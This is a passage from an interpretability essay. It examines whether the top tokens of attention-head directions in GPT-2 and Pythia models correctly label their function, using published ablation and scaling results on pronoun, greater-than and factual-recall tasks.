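In the OV and MLP matrices, a direction with a low mask still receives an input, but the input comes from a slightly different prompt with another right answer. If x is the input from the original prompt and x′ the input from the altered one, term k receives

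mₖ x + (1 − mₖ) x′

This keeps the model's internal vectors closer to normal than setting the term to zero would. In the QK matrices, however, the researchers simply reduced the masked terms.

The three tasks were indirect object identification, completing a tag question such as "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't" with "she" or "he", and continuing "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number greater than 14.

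| Task | Directions masked out | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 75% | 77% | 86% |
| Greater than | 95.2% | 0.23 | Not given | Not given | 33% |

Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned masks reproduced the original predictions much better than keeping the largest singular values or a random selection, which is further evidence that the size of a singular value is a poor guide to whether the model uses that direction. They also report that masking had little effect on performance in the pronoun and greater-than tasks. That fits the pronoun results, but in the greater-than task the masked model gave the same answer as the original only 33% of the time. Many numbers are correct in that task, so a different answer isn't necessarily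 wrong, but the masked model clearly doesn't reproduce the original in detail.

For the pronoun task, the researchers published the token lists of several directions and each direction's average activation, which is the bracketed term in the formula for the three claims. The table shows three of these directions, with the researchers' numbering.

| Direction | Top tokens | Singular value | Mask | Activation, "he" prompts | Activation, "she" prompts |
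|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 7, vector 1 | His, his, He | 8.87 | 1.00 | 0.115 | −0.453 |
| Layer 10, head 9, vector 0 | her, she, She | 9.15 | 1.00 | −0.273 | 0.652 |
| Layer 11, head 7, vector 0 | herself, Her, her | 22.07 | 0.00001 | 0.755 | 0.774 |

The direction in layer 11 has the largest singular value, and its top tokens are clearly feminine pronouns, but it is almost equally active whether the sentence is about a man or a woman. It writes 22.07 × 0.755 = 16.7 units in "he" prompts and 17.1 in "she" prompts. "Feminine pronouns" accurately describes what the direction writes, but readers would be wrong to infer that it becomes active when the subject is female. The directions in layers 9 and 10 do distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

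The model may still need the direction in layer 11, even though its mask is near zero. If the original and altered prompts give nearly the same activation, swapping the two activations changes almost nothing, so training can lower the mask without making the predictions worse. A direction with a low mask doesn't help to tell the two prompts apart, but it may still have a large constant effect on every prediction.

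The researchers then set the activation of each gender-related direction to its average in prompts of the opposite gender. In "he" prompts, this changed the average lead of "he" over "she" from 2.53 to −1.10 and flipped 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she". In "she" prompts, the average lead of "she" over "he" fell only from 2.84 to 1.01, and 4.7% of predictions flipped. Also doubling the singular values raised the share of flipped predictions to 100% in "he" prompts and 67% in "she" prompts. Multiplying them by 5 instead flipped all predictions in both.

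The results without amplification are the most informative, because they show how much the directions contribute at their normal strength. The directions carry a large part of the gender information in "he" prompts and less in "she" prompts. Ahmad and colleagues claim that such interventions flip predictions with perfect accuracy, but this holds only with amplification. They also made the change in the final residual stream, just before the unembedding, where a large enough change along a direction whose top tokens are "her" and "she" will almost inevitably produce "she". None of the four swaps they describe used random directions as a control.

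Guided by the masks, the researchers also labeled some QK directions by their activity on the indirect object prompts. In head 6 of layer 9, one direction gave names such as "Jerry" an average score of 3.52 and verbs such as "went" an average of −4.44. The researchers describe this direction as separating entities from actions, but in these prompts the entities are nouns and the actions are verbs, so "nouns versus verbs" also fits the data. Testing the direction on nouns that name actions, such as "arrival" and "departure", could help show which label is more accurate.

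### Why effects are hard to interpret

Removing a direction can have little effect because other components compensate. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.0, and a head contributes 2.0 of that. When the head is removed, a backup head might raise its own contribution from 0.2 to 1.7. The lead would then fall to 3.0 − 2.0 + 1.5 = 2.5, a drop of only a quarter of what the head normally contributes. An analyst could recover the full 2.0 by measuring the head's direct contribution before later components respond, or by holding the backup head at its original value.

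Franco and Crovella saw signs of such redundancy. Removing signals from two heads in layer 0 throughout the model did more damage than removing those from either head alone. Removing the signals only at the inputs to particular later heads had a smaller effect, which suggests that the information also travelled by other routes. Reducing the signals into head 6 in layer 9 alone lowered that head's attention, as expected, but raised the score of the right name. They suspect that this head has a different role from the other heads that supply names.

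An ablation can also have a large effect because it puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. The feminine direction in layer 11 had an average activation of 0.755 in "he" prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.020. Setting the activation to zero would move it about 38 standard deviations from its average and remove nearly 17 units of output. Replacing it with the average from "she" prompts would change the output by only 0.4 units. Zeroing would test whether the model depends on a constant push toward feminine pronouns, while the swap would test whether the direction carries information about gender.

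Using realistic replacements reduces this problem, but whether a head appears to perform a function can then depend on which text supplies them. In the greater-than task, earlier researchers compared ordinary prompts with ones in which the first year ended in 01. *Information Flow Routes* found the relevant heads just as important in both, because choosing a number above 01 still requires a comparison. When the first year ended in 00 instead, those heads became less important.

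A large effect on realistic inputs still doesn't show that the label is right. The "fire" result fits several labels, and so does the result for the holiday term that Cho and colleagues removed. An ablation supports one label over another only if the two labels predict different results.

### Deciding between two labels

Suppose the top tokens of a write direction in a late attention head are the list from Millidge and Black's verifier prompt that fits both "verbs" and "loss". To choose between the labels, the analyst needs words that fit only one of them.

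Before measuring anything, the analyst chooses 20 words for each row of the table below. Each word is a single token that isn't in the original list, and the four groups have similar word frequencies and vector lengths. The analyst also collects texts in which the direction has a clearly positive activation, then replaces that activation with its average over ordinary text. The results in the last column are invented.

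| Group | Examples | "Verbs" predicts | "Loss" predicts | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs about loss | perished, ruined | Fall | Fall | −2.0 |
| Other verbs | walked, built | Fall | Little change | −0.3 |
| Other words about loss | absence, grief | Little change | Fall | −1.5 |
| Neither | table, music | Little change | Little change | −0.1 |

The effect of being a verb is the average difference between verbs and other words, with loss held constant:

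½ [(−2.0 − (−1.5)) + (−0.3 − (−0.1))] = −0.35

The effect of being about loss, with word class held constant, is

½ [(−2.0 − (−0.3)) + (−1.5 − (−0.1))] = −1.55

"Loss" fits these numbers better. If both effects had been large, "verbs of loss" might have been a better label than either word alone. The analyst should also repeat the calculation with random directions from the head's write subspace, using changes of the same size. If those directions typically gave effects between −0.4 and 0.4, only the loss effect would be larger than expected by chance.

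So far, the test supports only a claim about what the direction writes. To test when the direction is active, the analyst needs new texts, chosen without looking at the head. Some should end where an ordinary verb is likely to come next, such as "Every morning the children", and others where a noun about loss is likely, such as "At the funeral she could not hide her". If "loss" also describes when the direction is active, its activation should be higher on the second group of texts.

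The texts should include different kinds of loss, such as lost keys, lost matches and deaths. If the activation were high only for deaths, "loss" would still describe the words the direction promotes, but it would be too broad a description of when the head promotes them.

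## A tested case: geography labels in factual recall

For several heads in the Pythia models, researchers have published both token lists and measurements of how the heads affect the model's answers. The measurements come from studies of what determines whether a model answers with a fact learned in training or a false statement from its prompt.

### Capital cities in Pythia-1.4B

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told the model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it what the capital of Poland is. An answer of "Warsaw" shows that the model relied on its training, while "London" shows that it relied on the prompt. They made 62,992 such prompts by pairing 248 countries with wrong capitals.

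To find heads that affect the choice, they applied the unembedding to each head's output on 200 prompts and compared the scores of the two cities. They then multiplied the value vectors of the most promising heads by various factors. Head 7 in layer 15 had the strongest effect. Multiplying its value vectors by a negative factor raised the share of answers naming the prompt's city from 26% to 86.2% on the full set, and lowered the share naming the remembered city from 43% to 4%.

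Multiplying the head's output by a negative factor reverses its effect, which changes the answer more than removing the head would. The best factor in the tuning runs was −0.7. If the head normally adds 2 to the remembered city's lead, removing it lowers the lead by 2, but multiplying its output by −0.7 lowers the lead by 3.4. The large change therefore shows how far the head can push the answer, and probably overstates how much the model normally depends on it. Strengthening the head raised the share of remembered answers only to about 50%.

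To explain the effect, Yu and colleagues listed the top ten tokens for the head's write directions. One list has "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens", and another has "Japan", "Taiwan" and "Tokyo". They concluded that the head promotes geographical words and doesn't represent truth in general.

The 64 printed lists cover only half of the head's possible terms. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), the model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so each of its 16 heads per layer has up to 128 terms. More than half of the lists include a place or nationality, but only about ten lists have at least five tokens out of ten that plainly name a place, people or language. Only about four reach seven, the lower end of Millidge and Black's threshold. Many others consist of similar letter combinations, such as "KM", "KL" and "KD". "Geography" is a reasonable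 label for the head, but not for most of its singular vectors taken individually.

For comparison, the researchers printed 64 lists for a head that favours the prompt's city, and none has a geographic theme. This makes it less likely that the procedure would find geography in any head. However, the paper calls the comparison head 19.4 in the token analysis, 19.14 in the scaling experiment and 19.12 in a summary table, so the lists may not belong to the head that the researchers scaled.

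Head 11 in layer 11 had a similar effect on the answers, but its lists were harder to interpret. A head can evidently influence the choice of capital without a readable geography theme in its lists.

The intervention also changed the form of the answers. The number beginning with "The capital of" and the country's name rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 gave the prompt's city. Yu and colleagues suggest that weakening the head leads the model to copy more from the prompt. If so, part of the effect may have little to do with geography. Questions in the same format about composers or inventors would help separate the two explanations.

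Instead, the researchers tried the same head and factor on COUNTERFACT, a collection of facts on many subjects. The model gave both remembered answers and prompt answers less often, and more of its answers were neither. Yu and colleagues think this may be because the head specialises in geography. But the prompts had also changed from questions to unfinished sentences, and the researchers didn't retune the factor. COUNTERFACT includes facts about places, so separate results for those would have been a better test of the label.

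### False statements on several subjects

*Tracing Facts or just Copies*, by Campregher, Chen and colleagues, separates its prompts by subject. The prompts come from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) and have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Here the true answer is "Apple" and the false one is "Google". The set has 10,000 prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

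For each head, the researchers apply the unembedding to what the head writes at the last position and calculate

Δ = score of the false answer − score of the true answer

Δ is positive when the head favours the false answer and negative when it favours the true one. If a head adds 0.5 to "Google", the false answer, and 0.2 to "Apple", the true one, Δ is 0.3. Δ can't distinguish recalling a fact from suppressing a falsehood, because it is −1.1 whether the head raises "Apple" by 1.1 or lowers "Google" by 1.1, with the other answer unchanged.

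Ortu and colleagues looked at the two scores separately. In GPT-2 small, the copy-suppressing head L10H7 and another head, L11H10, supply about 70% of the total negative Δ. Both attend mainly to the false answer and lower its score. When the researchers multiplied that attention by 5, the share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50%. The same change to L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to about 50%. People sometimes call these "factual" heads. In GPT-2, they work mostly by making the false answer less likely.

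Campregher and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the subjects and answers into categories, and checked the results by hand. They calculated Δ separately for prompts whose answers were places, languages or organisations. In GPT-2, they also compared sets of 124 prompts that differed only in the subject's category or only in the answer's, and found that the answer's category mattered much more than the subject's. The most influential GPT-2 heads contributed in every category, though to varying degrees, while some Pythia heads had a large effect in one category and almost none in another.

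### The labels beside the effects

After measuring these effects, the researchers read the singular vectors of six Pythia-6.9B heads to see whether the tokens matched them. They chose heads that were influential or varied interestingly between categories.

| Head | Answer it favours | Where the effect lies | Theme of the token lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20H18 | True | Places and languages | Places and languages |
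| L21H7 | True, but weakly | Organisations | Food, clothing and hobbies |
| L24H5 | False for places, true for languages | Places and languages | English-speaking Commonwealth countries |
| L19H31 | False | Places and languages | Some US geography, some materials |
| L16H17 | False | Organisations | Hard to interpret, no geography |
| L15H17 | False | All three categories | Mostly grammar |

L20H18 is the clearest success. It promotes the true answer more than any other head does, and its top tokens match the categories where it has an effect. L15H17 also fits, since its top tokens share no topic and it acts on every subject.

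L21H7's lists are easy to interpret, but their topics (food, clothing and hobbies) have no obvious connection with organisations. Campregher and colleagues note that this head contributes much less than L20H18, and describe the results as consistent with their hypothesis that a head's effect depends on the kind of answer. The head's small contribution makes the mismatch less important for the model's answers, but doesn't explain it. The category measurements support the hypothesis without any token lists, but L21H7's lists don't provide the corroboration they were meant to add.

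The researchers claim only a minor association between L19H31 and geography. They describe its other tokens as materials, such as "aluminum", "algae" and "almond", but all three begin with "al", so spelling may describe them just as well. They found L16H17 less interpretable and noted that it had no geographical tokens. That fits the head's lack of effect on places, but it isn't a reason to connect the head with organisations.

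If we exclude L15H17, the three heads with geographical tokens all act on places and languages, and the two without them act on organisations. Picking three of the five heads at random would produce this split one time in ten. This is some evidence that the top tokens are linked to what a head acts on, but it is weaker than the one-in-ten figure suggests because the researchers chose which heads to examine.

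L24H5 favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language. The label "Commonwealth geography" may describe the head's subject, but it doesn't explain the change of sign. The opposite effects nearly cancel, so the head's average Δ over all prompts is only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, and a search based on averages would miss it. Comparing prompts about Australia and Canada with prompts about Japan and Brazil could test the "Commonwealth" part of the label, but the published results aren't split by country.

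In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts and 28.6% of the Pythia prompts, the subject contains the true answer. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that in most of the GPT-2 prompts about vehicles and computers, the answer is the company that makes a product, and the product's name begins with the company's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". A head that seems to specialise in organisations might therefore be responding to an answer already in the prompt. Splitting the organisation prompts by whether they contain the answer would help check this.

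Such hints strongly affect GPT-2's answers. With the attention of L10H7 and L11H10 multiplied by 10, the model gave the true answer to 71% of the prompts that contained it and 23% of those that didn't. Dotsinski and colleagues also found that, without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so it may have had no fact to recall for many of the rest.

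### Suppressing true answers

If the "factual" heads suppress only falsehoods, strengthening them should do little harm when the prompt states the truth. Campregher and colleagues replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple", and multiplied the heads' attention to the true answer.

The share of true answers fell steadily as the attention increased. In GPT-2, it was below 90% when the attention was multiplied by 5 and below 70% when multiplied by 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it was also below 70% at a factor of 10, and the wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". The researchers conclude that the heads suppress copying in general, whether the statement is true or false.

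Research on ordinary web text supports this for L10H7. McDougall and colleagues looked at cases where the head attended strongly to a token. In 78% of them, that token was among the ten whose scores the head's direct effect lowered most.

Wiegman and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, partly disagree, describing the same kind of heads as regulators that penalise copying false information and reward copying true information. The results with true prompts count against this, but they come from heads strengthened to several times their normal level. Campregher and colleagues also strengthened random heads in the same layers of GPT-2, and with factors up to 10 the model mostly kept giving the false answer. But this control used false statements, so strengthening any head might still reduce true answers in the experiment with true prompts. Measuring each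 head's contribution at normal strength, on prompts that state the truth, would be a more direct test.

The label "places and languages" can therefore be right about L20H18's subject but omit what the head does with it. The same label would fit a head that recalls "France", one that copies "France" from the prompt, or one that suppresses it. An engineer who strengthened L20H18 to make a model more accurate about geography might make it less likely to repeat a correct statement.

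Names based on a head's role have problems too. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), half of the top heads that favoured the prompt under one kind of conflict favoured the model's memory under another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt that the roles Yu and colleagues found will generalise. Specialised heads may also be harder to find in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found much less specialisation, and changing individual heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

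### Missing checks

None of the labels came from blind readers. Yu and colleagues already knew that their head affected answers about capitals, and Campregher and colleagues knew which categories each head affected. They write that L20H18's tokens relate to places and languages "as expected", so confirmation bias could have influenced the label. A reader who hasn't seen the effects could sort the six heads' token lists by the category they seem to match.

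The lists also lack a proper null comparison. Yu and colleagues compared two heads chosen for their opposite effects, and the reproduction used random heads only to test what happens when attention increases. Reading the lists for random heads in the same layers would show how common geographical themes are in Pythia.

Finally, neither study removed the directions it interpreted. Yu and colleagues scaled a whole head, and Campregher and colleagues scaled a head's attention to one token. Both changes affect all of a head's write directions at once, so even a large effect can't show that the directions with geographical tokens caused it.

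The prompts about capitals would suit such a test. Head 7 in layer 15 has one write direction with "Japan" and "Tokyo" among its top tokens, and another with "Greece" and "Athens". An analyst could replace the activation of the Japanese direction with its average over ordinary text, measure the scores of "Tokyo" in prompts about Japan and "Athens" in prompts about Greece, and then repeat this for the Greek direction. If each change mainly lowered the score of its own capital, and random directions from the head's write subspace had no such effect, that would support the two labels. If both changes lowered both scores equally, "geography" might still describe the head, but the labels for the two countries would be wrong.
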